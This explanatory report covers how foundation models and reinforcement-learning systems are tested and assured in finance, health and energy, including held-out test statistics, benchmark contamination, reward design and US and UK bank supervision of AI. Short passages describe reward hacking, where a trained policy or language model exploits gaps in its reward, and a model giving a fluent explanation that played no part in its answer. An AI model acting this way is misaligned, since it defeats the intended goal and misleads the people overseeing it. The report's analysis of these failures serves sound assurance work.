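# Testing, explaining and assuring foundation models and reinforcement-learning systems in finance, health and energy

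## How foundation models and reinforcement-learning systems are trained, and why that makes them hard to test

A foundation model is a machine-learning model that developers train on very broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Large language models, which generate text, are the main kind. In reinforcement learning (RL), a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and learns to favour the actions that lead to the highest total reward. Systems of both kinds exist in finance, health care and electricity, some as products and some only as research. Examples include assistants that answer bank employees' questions, policies for dosing drugs in intensive care, and controllers for overloaded power lines.

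In finance, health and energy, a supervisor can ask for evidence that a system is fit for its purpose, both before and during its use. Most of the established methods for producing that evidence were developed for an older kind of model, and they worked so well for fairly specific reasons.

### What a held-out test set establishes

In supervised learning, developers collect examples with known answers, such as past loans marked "repaid" or "defaulted", and fit a model that predicts the answer from the other information. They hold back some examples for testing, and the share of these that the model gets wrong is its measured error. A supervisor wants to know the true error, which is the share the model would get wrong across the whole population of cases it will meet. *Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, states the assumption usually used to link the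 two, which is that training and test data are independent draws from identical distributions.

Grant that, and an inequality that Hoeffding published in 1963 gives a margin of error. Let n be the number of test cases and δ the accepted chance of being misled. In the form that appears in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), with probability at least 1 − δ,

|measured error − true error| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

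With 10,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the margin is √(ln 40 / 20,000), or about 0.0136. A bank that measures 92% accuracy on 10,000 randomly drawn loans can therefore be 95% confident that the true accuracy is within about 1.4 percentage points of that, between 90.6% and 93.4%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

The formula includes nothing about the model, so a neural network with a billion parameters gets the same margin as a scorecard with ten. An outside examiner can therefore trust the number without understanding the model that produced it. This holds only if the cases are independent draws from the population in which the model will be used, someone can mark each answer, and the model was chosen without sight of the test results and stays the same.

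Daily use tends to break the condition about the population. Suppose a diagnostic model errs on 5% of patients under 65 and 15% of older ones. On a test set with four younger patients for every older one, its error rate is 7%. In a hospital where 70% of patients are over 65, the same model errs 12% of the time, far outside a margin of 1.4 points, although the model itself has not changed. A distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers trained or tested a system on and the data it receives in use. In this example only the mix of patients changed, but the relation between input and answer can change too, as when a rise in interest rates causes borrowers who used to repay to default.

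Reusing a test set also weakens the guarantee. If developers fix 20 models in advance and test them all on the same 10,000 cases, the margin that covers all of them widens to about 1.8 points, which is still tolerable. But if they design the second model in response to the first one's result, information from the test set has leaked to them and the set is no longer a fresh sample. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of *Dive into Deep Learning*, calls this adaptive overfitting. Hardt and Recht's *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that popular test sets often go through tens of thousands of evaluations.

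In practice the damage has been smaller than the theory allows. On Kaggle, a competition site, contestants submit models repeatedly against one held-out set, and a second, unused set decides the winner. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) compared the public and final rankings in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of serious overfitting. Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems adds in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that model rankings carry over well from one dataset to another, while absolute accuracies do not, even between similar datasets. A researcher can choose between two designs using rankings alone, but a regulator deciding whether 92% accuracy is good enough needs the absolute figure.

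### How developers build a foundation model

Training starts with predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers gather a huge body of text and adjust the model to assign high probability to each token given the ones before it. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) writes the probability of a text x₁, …, x_T as the product of the terms P(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}), and training raises that product across the collection. The collection can be so large because the text already contains the correct next tokens, so nobody has to label the examples.

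*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) shows how much data training can involve. It describes a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, whose builders published the whole training pipeline. The models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, which would take a person reading five tokens a second without a break about 37,000 years. They were then trained on another 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then on 50 or 100 billion more, depending on the model's size, so that they could handle long documents.

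Because the training data used at this stage is not fully known, testers cannot be sure that a test case is new to the model. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, observed in *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for outside advisers, that developers themselves typically cannot know everything in such datasets. Outsiders know much less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose, and the average was about 41 points out of 100. Training data was among the most opaque subjects, and no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported.

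Overlap between training and test data can badly distort results. Ettinger and colleagues cite experiments on other models in which spurious rewards improved test scores as much as true rewards did, because the test questions were already in the training data. Models that forecast electricity demand or prices face the same problem. *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* (2026) notes that developers pretrain time-series foundation models on the public repositories that later supply the test sets, so good performance is hard to distinguish from recall. It proposes distorting each test series during evaluation, using stress settings the model has not been exposed to. This stops a model from passing by memorising the original series, but it can still pass the chosen stresses and fail under one the test omits.

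A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably do what a user asks. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on prompts paired with good replies until it produces answers in the right form. Two more conditions, a fixed task and a bounded output, no longer hold at this stage. An older credit model returns only a probability of default, whereas a fine-tuned language model accepts any request and can return any string of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible replies of 100 tokens, and most requests have no single correct reply to compare the output with.

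The FDA's briefing gives an example of how this can take a product beyond its stated purpose. Conventional software might look up whether a herb and a drug interact and summarise what the literature reports. A generative version with the same stated purpose could also recommend a different combination to the patient, which would be treatment advice, a function nobody had submitted for review.

Developers have responded with benchmarks, which are collections of tasks with a scoring rule, but these mostly lack the properties that made the old test set informative. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 17.1% used random sampling to choose any of their items, and without random draws Hoeffding's margin has no clear meaning. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to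 compare results, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. A high benchmark score may still be informative about a bank's own work, but this has to be shown. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) requires evidence that scores stay similar across the other relevant tasks and data, and that the chosen measure is informative about the other measures that matter.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. With human feedback, people compare pairs of replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, then adjust the language model to make its replies score higher. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes shortcuts that tune the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. Feedback can also come from another AI system instead of people. Where a program can check the result,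 as with a sum or a piece of code, the reward can simply be whether the check succeeds.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this stage, reports that developers of reasoning models and agents often skip preference tuning. It also stresses that reinforcement learning can strengthen an attempt only if the model already makes it.

Much of the training data at this stage comes from the model itself, so nobody can write down the full dataset in advance. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), which measures the energy that Olmo 3 consumed, describes two linked workloads, a generator that produces replies and a trainer that updates the model on them. Olmo 3's developers discarded prompts that the model already answered correctly too often, since those gave it little to learn from. There is also a risk that the training reward and the later test measure nearly the same thing. *From Approximation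 to Emergence* (2026) warns that once a score becomes the target, models and developers may specialise in whatever produces the score.

A hospital supplier or a bank then takes a model that another firm built and adds instructions, documents, software tools and perhaps further fine-tuning. The FDA compares this with a manufacturer's use of off-the-shelf software, in which the manufacturer gives up control of the software's life cycle but remains responsible for the device. The agency distinguishes "locked" models from "unlocked" ones, which continue to learn, and by November 2024 it had authorised no unlocked AI device. Even with a locked model, it is easy to lose track of which version is in use. If a supplier replaces the underlying model or an employee rewrites the standing instructions, the test results on file are for the old system.

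A generative model can also give different outputs for the same input. Suppose one model answers the same 90% of questions correctly every time and always fails the rest, while another has a 90% chance of answering any given question correctly. Both score about 90% in a single pass through a large test. A bank could send the questions the first model fails to a person, if it can identify them, but this would not work for the second model because it might fail any question. The bank can tell the two models apart only by running the test repeatedly.

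### Reinforcement learning in symbols

The usual mathematical description of a reinforcement-learning problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) giving the probability of the next state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The scheme is very flexible, and the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives examples of actions ranging from setting the voltage on a robot arm's motor to deciding whether to go to graduate school.

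One example is a battery that holds one unit of electricity. Each hour the price is $20 or $60 with equal chance, regardless of earlier prices. The state is the battery's charge (empty or full) together with the current price, and the actions are buy, sell and wait. The reward is the money received in that hour, which is negative when buying. A policy, written π, is a rule that maps each state to an action or to probabilities of actions. One possible policy is to buy when the battery is empty and the price is $20, sell when it is full and the price is $60, and otherwise wait.

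The return is the discounted sum of rewards from now on, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Because prices are random, the return is random too. The value V^π(s) is the expected return when the system starts in state s and follows policy π, and Q^π(s, a) is the expected return when it starts in s, takes action a first and then follows π. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives both definitions. With γ = 0.9 and the hour's price not yet known, the battery policy has an expected return of $80 from an empty battery and $120 from a full one.

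In the state "empty, price $20", buying costs $20 at once and leaves the battery full, so Q is −20 + 0.9 × 120 = $88. Waiting costs nothing and leaves the battery empty, so Q is 0.9 × 80 = $72. Buying therefore has the higher value despite its lower immediate reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) puts confusing reward with value first in a list of practical pitfalls. The distinction also means that an examiner can't judge any single decision of a policy by its immediate result.

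In real problems, the system can rarely observe everything that affects the outcome. A hospital's records, for example, do not contain the patient's full condition, so two patients with the same recorded state can respond differently to the same drug. This is called a partially observable MDP. A policy that looks sound on the recorded states may depend on something the records leave out.

### The reward as a substitute for a specification

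In ordinary software engineering, someone writes down what the system must do, and testers check its behaviour against those requirements. Reinforcement learning replaces most of the written requirements with a numerical reward. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the reward hypothesis behind this approach, which is that designers can express goals as reward signals and a system that maximises the signal will accomplish those goals. Whether it does depends on what the designers include in the reward.

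In the battery example, buying at $20 and selling at $60 earns $40. Suppose each cycle also uses up $50 of the battery's life, a cost the designers left out of the reward. The policy above then maximizes its reward but loses $10 per cycle. More training will not fix this, and a larger test will not reveal it if the test measures the same reward. Testers can find the error only by comparing the policy with a requirement from outside the MDP.

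Training sometimes produces a policy that exploits the gap between the reward and the intended goal. If the reward counted electricity sales but ignored the cost of purchases, a policy that bought at any price would score very well. Srivastava and Aggarwal list such reward hacking among the persistent problems of language-model training, where the reward model only approximates what people prefer. A common safeguard penalises the model for drifting too far from its earlier version, which limits the damage but doesn't correct the reward.

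Adding penalties for danger is an obvious remedy, but Bragg and Habli (2018) point out in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* that an overly protective choice of rewards and penalties can remove the benefit of using RL, while too liberal a choice raises the risk. Somebody therefore has to decide how much income offsets how much danger, and an examiner can reasonably ask who decided and on what grounds.

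### Where an RL system's data come from

An RL system's actions help determine what it sees next, whereas a diagnostic model's reading of one scan does not affect which scan arrives next. A policy that keeps a battery full, for example, faces different situations from one that keeps it empty. A test set collected under an old policy therefore does not represent the conditions a new policy will work in. Supervised models can also affect their own data, though to a lesser degree. A bank that uses a credit model, for instance, never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

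Successive hours of one run also depend on each other, so an examiner cannot count 10,000 hours as 10,000 independent cases. Whole runs can be independent, so if developers run a fixed policy 10,000 times from randomly drawn starting points and record whether each run ends in failure, Hoeffding's margin of 1.4 points again applies to the failure rate. But that is the failure rate in the environment where the runs took place, which for a patient or a power grid is hardly ever the real one.

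The severity of this problem depends on how developers train the system. In online training, the system acts in its real environment and learns from the results. The data are genuine, but the system has to try actions whose effects it has not yet learned, and few hospitals or grid operators would accept that. In offline training, it learns from records of decisions made by other people or systems. This exposes nobody to an experiment, but the records may hold few or no examples of the actions the new policy would choose. Estimating the policy's performance from these records requires off-policy evaluation, the statistical method at issue in the case of the AI Clinician, a system for treating sepsis. In simulator training, the system practises on a computer model of the environment. It can make millions of mistakes without real-world harm, but it can also come to depend on features that only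 the simulator has, as work on power networks illustrates.

Systems also differ in whether they keep learning after deployment. Bragg and Habli argue that traditional safety methods rely on predictable software, whereas a program that learns may change its decisions over time. They call for monitoring during operation to detect when a system is moving towards an unsafe state. Their argument is strongest for systems that continue to learn in use. A policy frozen before deployment is an ordinary function from states to actions, so engineers can test it repeatedly or, if it is small enough, prove properties of it, although the environment in which it operates still changes.

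### Where the two kinds of system meet

Developers now train language models with RL, so the two families overlap. In the terms above, the language model is the policy, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the choice of the next token. For a single reply, this MDP has deterministic transitions because the next state is just the old text plus the chosen token, so almost all the difficulty comes from the reward.

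That changes when the model can use tools. A model that queries a database, sends a message or places an order changes what it will see next, in ways its developers may not be able to predict. It has the unknown training data and unbounded outputs of a foundation model, and its inputs depend on its own actions, as an RL system's do. *From Approximation to Emergence* concludes that checking a foundation model under changing conditions is closer to monitoring a dynamical system than to certifying a static classifier. That seems right for tool-using models, but it leaves open what a supervisor should demand on the first day, before there is anything to monitor.

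### The vocabulary of approval

Engineers and regulators distinguish verification from validation. Verification checks that a system meets its written specification, for example that the battery controller never lets the charge fall below 10%. Validation checks that the system is fit for its intended use in its real setting, for example that the controller makes money at this substation through a winter. The controller with the faulty reward could pass verification and fail validation. Machine-learning practitioners use "validation" differently, and their "validation set" is a portion of data for tuning a model before the final test.

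Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence and argument, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional network, describes an assurance case as a claim about a property of a system, with the arguments and evidence that support it. When the property is safety, it is usually called a safety case. Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product or process meets stated requirements, so its value depends largely on the quality of those requirements.

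This vocabulary reflects older assumptions. One of the club's objectives for autonomous systems used to refer to operational inputs inconsistent with "training, test and verification data". The club's working group changed the phrase to "training inputs" in 2022 because the old wording implied supervised learning.

Explainability is the extent to which someone can explain a model's output to a human. Many writers use interpretability as a synonym, but it is useful to reserve that word for models whose workings a person can follow directly, such as a scorecard that adds up ten weighted numbers. A large neural network is not interpretable in this sense, so explaining its outputs requires an additional method. The faithfulness of an explanation is the extent to which it reflects what actually produced the output. A clear explanation may still be unfaithful. For instance, a language model can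 give a fluent reason that had no part in its answer.

The table lists the assumptions behind held-out testing and shows how they can fail for foundation models and for reinforcement-learning systems. A language model that acts through tools can have the failures in both columns.

| Assumption | Foundation model | RL policy |
|---|---|---|
| There is one fixed task | Fails: each prompt can set a new one | Usually holds: the reward defines the task |
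| Examiners can mark each output | Often fails: replies are free text | Often fails: an action's worth appears only later |
| Examiners know the training data | Usually fails: the data are vast and mostly undisclosed | Can hold for offline records; otherwise the system's own actions shape the data |
| Test cases match the population in use | Often fails: users and purposes vary | Often fails: a new policy reaches new states |
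| The system does not affect the cases it meets | Holds for single questions, fails with tools | Fails |
| The tested version is the version in use | Fails when a supplier or user changes the model or its instructions | Holds for a frozen policy, fails if learning continues |
| The training target is the behaviour people want | Fails in part: next-token prediction and learned rewards are stand-ins | Fails wherever the reward omits something that matters |

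## US bank model rules and their exclusion of generative AI

US bank supervisors have issued guidance on models since at least 1997, when the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published examination guidance on credit scoring. From 2011 the main guidance was SR 11-7, which the OCC and the Federal Reserve developed together and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted in 2017. In April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with narrower guidance that excludes generative AI. A bank's model for predicting defaults and its language-model assistant now fall under different documents. The OCC wrote the document that fits the assistant for its own examiners, not for banks.

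### What SR 11-7 asked for

Before the 2008 financial crisis, many institutions relied on risk and valuation models that underestimated how far losses would move together under extreme stress, and too few independent people were able to object. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* gives this as the reason for SR 11-7, which asked banks to list, document and validate their models. Validation consisted of conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring, and banks were to subject the whole process to "effective challenge" by people with no stake in the model.

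Take a model that predicts whether a borrower will default within 12 months. It uses the percentage of income that goes on debt payments (D) and the number of payments missed in the past year (M), and it computes the probability of default as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −5 + 0.06 D + 0.8 M.

A borrower who spends 30% of income on debt and has missed no payments gets z = −3.2 and a default probability of 3.9%. One missed payment raises that probability to 8.3%.

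To assess conceptual soundness, a validator checks whether the model's design makes sense, apart from how well it predicts. The validator asks why the developers chose these two variables, whether both weights have the expected sign, how the developers defined default, and which loans they fitted the model to. If all the loans date from 2015 to 2019, the data include no recession, and testing the model on a held-out sample of the same loans will not show how well it predicts defaults during one.

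Outcomes analysis compares predictions with what happened, usually by back-testing on a period that the developers did not use. If a model gives each of 2,000 loans a default probability of about 3%, the bank expects about 60 defaults. If the loans default independently, the standard deviation is √(2,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), or about 7.6, so 45 to 75 defaults would be unremarkable, while 84 would be more than three standard deviations above the expected number. But borrowers tend to default together in a recession, so the true range is wider, and in a bad year 84 defaults might reflect the economy more than a fault in the model. The validator has to check the probabilities themselves as well as how they rank borrowers. If every probability were half what it should be, the ranking would stay the same, but the bank would charge too little interest for the risk.

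Defaults can take a year to show up, so a bank also monitors incoming borrowers for distribution shift. A common tool is the population stability index, which sorts borrowers into score bands and adds up (a − e) × ln(a / e) over the bands, where e is a band's share of borrowers when the bank built the model and a is its share now. If the low-, medium- and high-risk bands held 50%, 30% and 20% of borrowers when the bank built the model and now hold 35%, 35% and 30%, the index is about 0.10. By a common rule of thumb, values between 0.1 and 0.25 call for a closer look. The index detects only changes in the mix of scores. If borrowers with the same scores start to default more often, the index can stay at zero, and the bank will find out only from the defaults.

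Effective challenge requires reviewers with the expertise to find faults, the independence to report them, and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. Suppose a validator objects that the loan-default model was built on loans from good years and asks for a safety margin. The review does not count as effective challenge if the head of lending can dismiss the objection without giving a reason.

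All of this is practical for the default model because it has two inputs, the bank holds the data, and the bank eventually learns whether each loan defaulted. None of these conditions holds for a language model bought from an outside supplier.

### The April 2026 replacement

The agencies issued the new guidance on 17 April 2026, as SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC. The OCC's announcement, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the agency's handbook on the subject and the 1997 guidance on credit scoring. The joint text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps much of the old structure, including effective challenge and the three elements of validation.

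The agencies have narrowed the definition of a model. SR 11-7 covered any quantitative method that applied statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to produce quantitative estimates. The new definition covers only "complex" quantitative methods and drops mathematical theories from the list. It also excludes simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet calculation, and deterministic rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The agencies don't specify how complex a method must be, but they state that the principles apply to traditional statistical models, so the default model is presumably still covered.

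The work a covered model requires now depends mainly on its materiality, which combines exposure (how much business depends on the output) with purpose (what the bank uses the output for). The default model is highly material and warrants rigorous validation if the bank uses it to set loss reserves on $5 billion of mortgages. A bank that used it only to decide who receives a brochure might judge it immaterial and do little more than list it, check its performance and watch for a change of use. The agencies treat a model's inherent risk, which rises with its complexity and number of assumptions, as a separate factor.

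The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Most US banks are smaller than this, but the guidance may still be relevant to those that have many complex models or do business outside traditional community banking.

Some of the changes accommodate older, non-generative machine learning. Where a validator cannot usefully examine a model's theory, the agencies accept that measuring interpretability or comparing the model with others may be more practical. They also treat the rigour of a validation as more important than the validators' position in the organisation. A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validating it if it takes precautions, such as limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

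The guidance is not enforceable in itself. The agencies say they will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, but in a footnote they leave open the possibility of acting over violations of law, or over "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. However, American Banker reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule even though the agencies had called it guidance.

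Another footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance. The only reason the agencies give is that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". They do not define generative or agentic AI, but in ordinary use the first produces content such as text, and the second carries out tasks with limited human direction. For any tool outside the guidance, the agencies say that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its controls. A bank therefore still has to decide how to control its language model, but the agencies no longer describe what good controls would be.

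A single process can use both a model that the guidance covers and one that it excludes. Suppose a lender uses a language model to read applicants' bank statements and extract D, the debt percentage, for the default model. The guidance covers only the default model. But because it treats data quality as part of testing, a careful validator would compare a sample of the extracted figures with figures that people had read from the same statements. This would also test the language model, though only for this one task.

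### Is a reinforcement-learning policy a model?

Reinforcement learning is also hard to fit into the definition. Suppose a bank trains a policy to deal with customers who have fallen behind on a loan. The state consists of the balance, the days overdue and the record of past contacts, and the actions are to call, to offer a lower monthly payment or to wait. The policy processes data by a statistical method, as the definition requires, but it outputs an instruction, such as to call a customer, instead of the estimate that the definition also requires.

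Whether an RL system fits the definition seems to depend on how the engineers built it. In some RL methods, the system estimates the value Q of each action and takes the action with the highest value. If Q is $310 for a call and $340 for a lower payment, it offers the lower payment. Both figures are quantitative estimates, and a validator could compare the $340 with the money that the bank later collects. In other methods, the system learns the policy directly and outputs only a probability for each action. A 70% probability of calling is also a number, but it describes the system's own behavior, so a validator has no outcome to compare it with. Two systems built in these different ways could treat every customer identically, but only the one that estimates values would clearly contain a model.

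The exclusion for rule-based software probably doesn't cover a trained reinforcement-learning (RL) policy, even a frozen one that always takes the same action in the same state, because the policy's design is based on statistical theory. The exclusion for agentic AI might cover it. "Agentic AI" usually refers to language models that carry out tasks with software tools, but RL researchers call any system that learns to act an "agent". If the agencies meant the broader sense, a policy that acts by itself is outside the guidance, whatever it outputs.

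On the most defensible reading, the guidance covers an RL system that gives staff estimates to act on, but probably not one that chooses and carries out the actions itself. The second use is usually riskier, so it has the stronger case for coverage. The handbook that the OCC withdrew in April addressed this gap by calling for risk management to match the risk of the function that an AI system supported, whether or not the system counted as a model. The new footnote on tools outside the guidance is a weaker substitute.

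A bank can still control much of the risk through the parts that clearly are models. If it trained the collections policy on a simulator that predicts how customers respond to calls and offers, the simulator produces quantitative estimates, and the bank should validate it like any other model. (Trading algorithms, which also output actions, come under rules of their own.)

### The OCC's framework for examiners

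Almost seven months later, on 4 November 2026, the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super Intelligence", or SI, has been the US government's official name for AI since autumn 2026 and does not imply superhuman ability. The bulletin introduced a framework for examiners reviewing banks' use of AI in lending, payments, fraud detection, customer service and other ordinary business. The OCC describes the framework as more applicable to generative and agentic systems, since the April guidance covers the others. But the agency does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, as Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports, and does not intend it to create new expectations or enforceable standards.

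The framework has sixteen components in six groups, or pillars. Two of the components, human control and cybersecurity, appear under two pillars each.

| Pillar | What examiners consider | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What follows if its output or action is wrong | Risk classification |
| Control | What prevents unsafe or unauthorised actions | Human control, model risk, data, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity |
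| Oversight | Who watches the system and who answers for it | Governance, human control, performance monitoring, reporting |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and carry on | Operational resilience, cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What evidence there is that the controls still work | Testing, documentation, outside suppliers, internal audit and independent challenge |

The OCC also includes an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. A bank may classify a use by its potential consequences, how much agency people transfer to the system, and the degree of human oversight, rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. That agent might not count as a model under the April guidance, because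 it follows deterministic rules. The method also makes the policy for overdue loans easier to classify. Without having to decide whether the policy's output is an estimate, an examiner can consider only whether it can change a customer's payments without anyone's approval, and what happens if it does so wrongly.

According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary of the framework, the classification also depends on whether the bank can reverse a decision, how sensitive the data are, and how much other systems depend on the one being classified. The framework distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves each output before it takes effect, from a human on the loop, who watches the system and has the authority and practical means to step in.

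The volume of work limits whether a person can approve each of an agent's actions. If an agent handles 20,000 refund requests a day and a person needs one minute to review each, approving them all takes 333 hours, or about 42 people working eight-hour shifts. At that scale a bank will probably put a human on the loop, monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed. The bank then needs evidence that this person notices errors in time to stop them.

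The OCC considers some established model-risk principles "instructive" for generative and agentic systems, but suggests that banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of their model-risk work to a system's potential consequences, how quickly it changes, how its outputs vary, and its reliance on suppliers that keep updating it. These adjustments are sensible, but they leave the bank to work out the hardest part of applying the principles. For example, before a bank can do any outcomes analysis on a language-model assistant, it must decide what counts as a correct reply and who marks the replies.

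The monitoring component is more specific and suggests that a bank look beyond average performance to rare events that could cause material harm. Such events are hard to find before deployment. If an assistant makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.905). A bank can respond by running more tests, searching deliberately for failures, or limiting what the assistant can do.

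The range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may all depend on how material the use is. The OCC groups independent challenge with internal audit, and says that uses with graver consequences may warrant more independent validation. These statements indicate what an examiner should look at, but they do not commit the OCC to any particular test or pass mark, so two examiners could apply them to the same assistant and disagree about whether the bank has tested it enough.

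### Whether banks have a standard to meet

The main criticism, made in an American Banker article, is that the agencies removed SR 11-7 without a replacement. The article accepts that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models was slowing careful adoption, and that the agencies were right to remove a framework that did not fit. But SR 11-7 attached named people to each model, including an owner and an independent validator. When several AI agents share a process, one agent's output is the next one's input, so an error can spread before anyone responsible for a single agent sees it. Examiners will still ask a bank how it tests and challenges such a system, and the bank has to guess which answers will satisfy them.

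State attorneys general have also objected. They want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026).

Defenders of the agencies reply that banks' general duties still apply. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks must address the risks even though the speed of progress makes definitive guidance impractical. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, points out that examiners already have tools for checking that AI systems operate safely. By June 2026 the OCC and the Federal Reserve were raising AI in every routine examination, mostly to gather facts, according to Quartz (2026), citing Reuters. Examiners asked what technical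 limits banks had set on the systems, how people reviewed the output, and whether the bank could shut a system down in an emergency.

Rapid change is a strong argument against detailed technical rules, since a required accuracy score on a named benchmark could be useless within a year, but it is a much weaker argument against principles. SR 11-7 lasted 15 years, through large changes in modelling, because it specified the kinds of evidence a bank should have and left the choice of tests open. The agencies could have asked for the same kinds of evidence about generative AI without prescribing any method.

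The argument from general duties depends on supervisors enforcing those duties, and supervisors have recently made enforcement harder. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports that the two agencies adopted standards that direct examiners towards material financial risks and away from concerns about process and documentation. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve began to review its outstanding findings against banks, and it will downgrade or close those not based on threats to safety and soundness, according to its *Supervisory Developments*. Weak testing usually appears first as a problem of process and documentation, and a bank that never tested its assistant properly may have no losses until something goes wrong. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked the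 agencies to drop the new limits, arguing that they could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks.

State regulators may fill part of the gap. They supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September 2026 their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use when inspecting AI, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

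The federal agencies described the April exclusion as a stage in a longer process. In the OCC's bulletin, they promised that "in the near future" they would issue a request for information (a formal call for public comment) on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They do not appear to have issued it by early December 2026.

Supervisors elsewhere have written principles that cover these systems. The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's definition of a model, in force since May 2024, allows qualitative as well as quantitative outputs. These can include a paragraph of text or an instruction to call a customer, although the policy applies only to firms with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed separate guidelines on AI risk that explicitly include generative AI and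 AI agents. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions included AI and machine learning in its definition of a model in guideline E-23, which takes effect on 1 May 2027. From then on, a US bank with a Canadian subsidiary could have a language model that its Canadian supervisor treats as a model but its US supervisors do not.

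## Testing a bank's language-model assistant

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers, has long said it will not write special rules for AI. Its existing rules therefore apply to generative systems, which the US agencies left out of their model guidance. Firms have struggled to work out what the FCA's rules require in new situations, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins. One of the FCA's responses is AI Live Testing, in which its staff and a specialist testing company help firms prepare AI systems for real customers and markets.

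### The FCA's AI Live Testing

The FCA proposed the scheme in April 2025 and received 67 responses, mostly from consultancies, technology companies and other organisations it does not regulate. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) sets out their views, which are not FCA policy. Many firms had run trials that worked technically but went no further, partly because of regulatory uncertainty. Almost all respondents noted that AI systems can give different results for identical inputs, and that firms find it hard to decide how much testing is enough. Respondents asked whether 90% accuracy is enough or 95% is needed, and whether a system needs only to match human staff before it is used or must do much better.

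Seven firms joined the first group, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander. Many of their systems were for consumers, and the FCA lists uses including debt resolution, financial advice, complaints handling, and help with spending and saving. A second group of eight firms, including Barclays, Experian and UBS, began testing in April 2026. Their uses include investment support, credit-score insights, payments made by AI agents, and money-laundering detection (FCA, 2026).

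The testing company is Advai, a London firm that specialises in automated AI testing. Advai (2025) says its job is to study how the firms develop, test and deploy AI, identify which assurance methods work, and help define good practice. The FCA offers participants tailored support, not certification, and a bank that takes part must still meet the ordinary rules.

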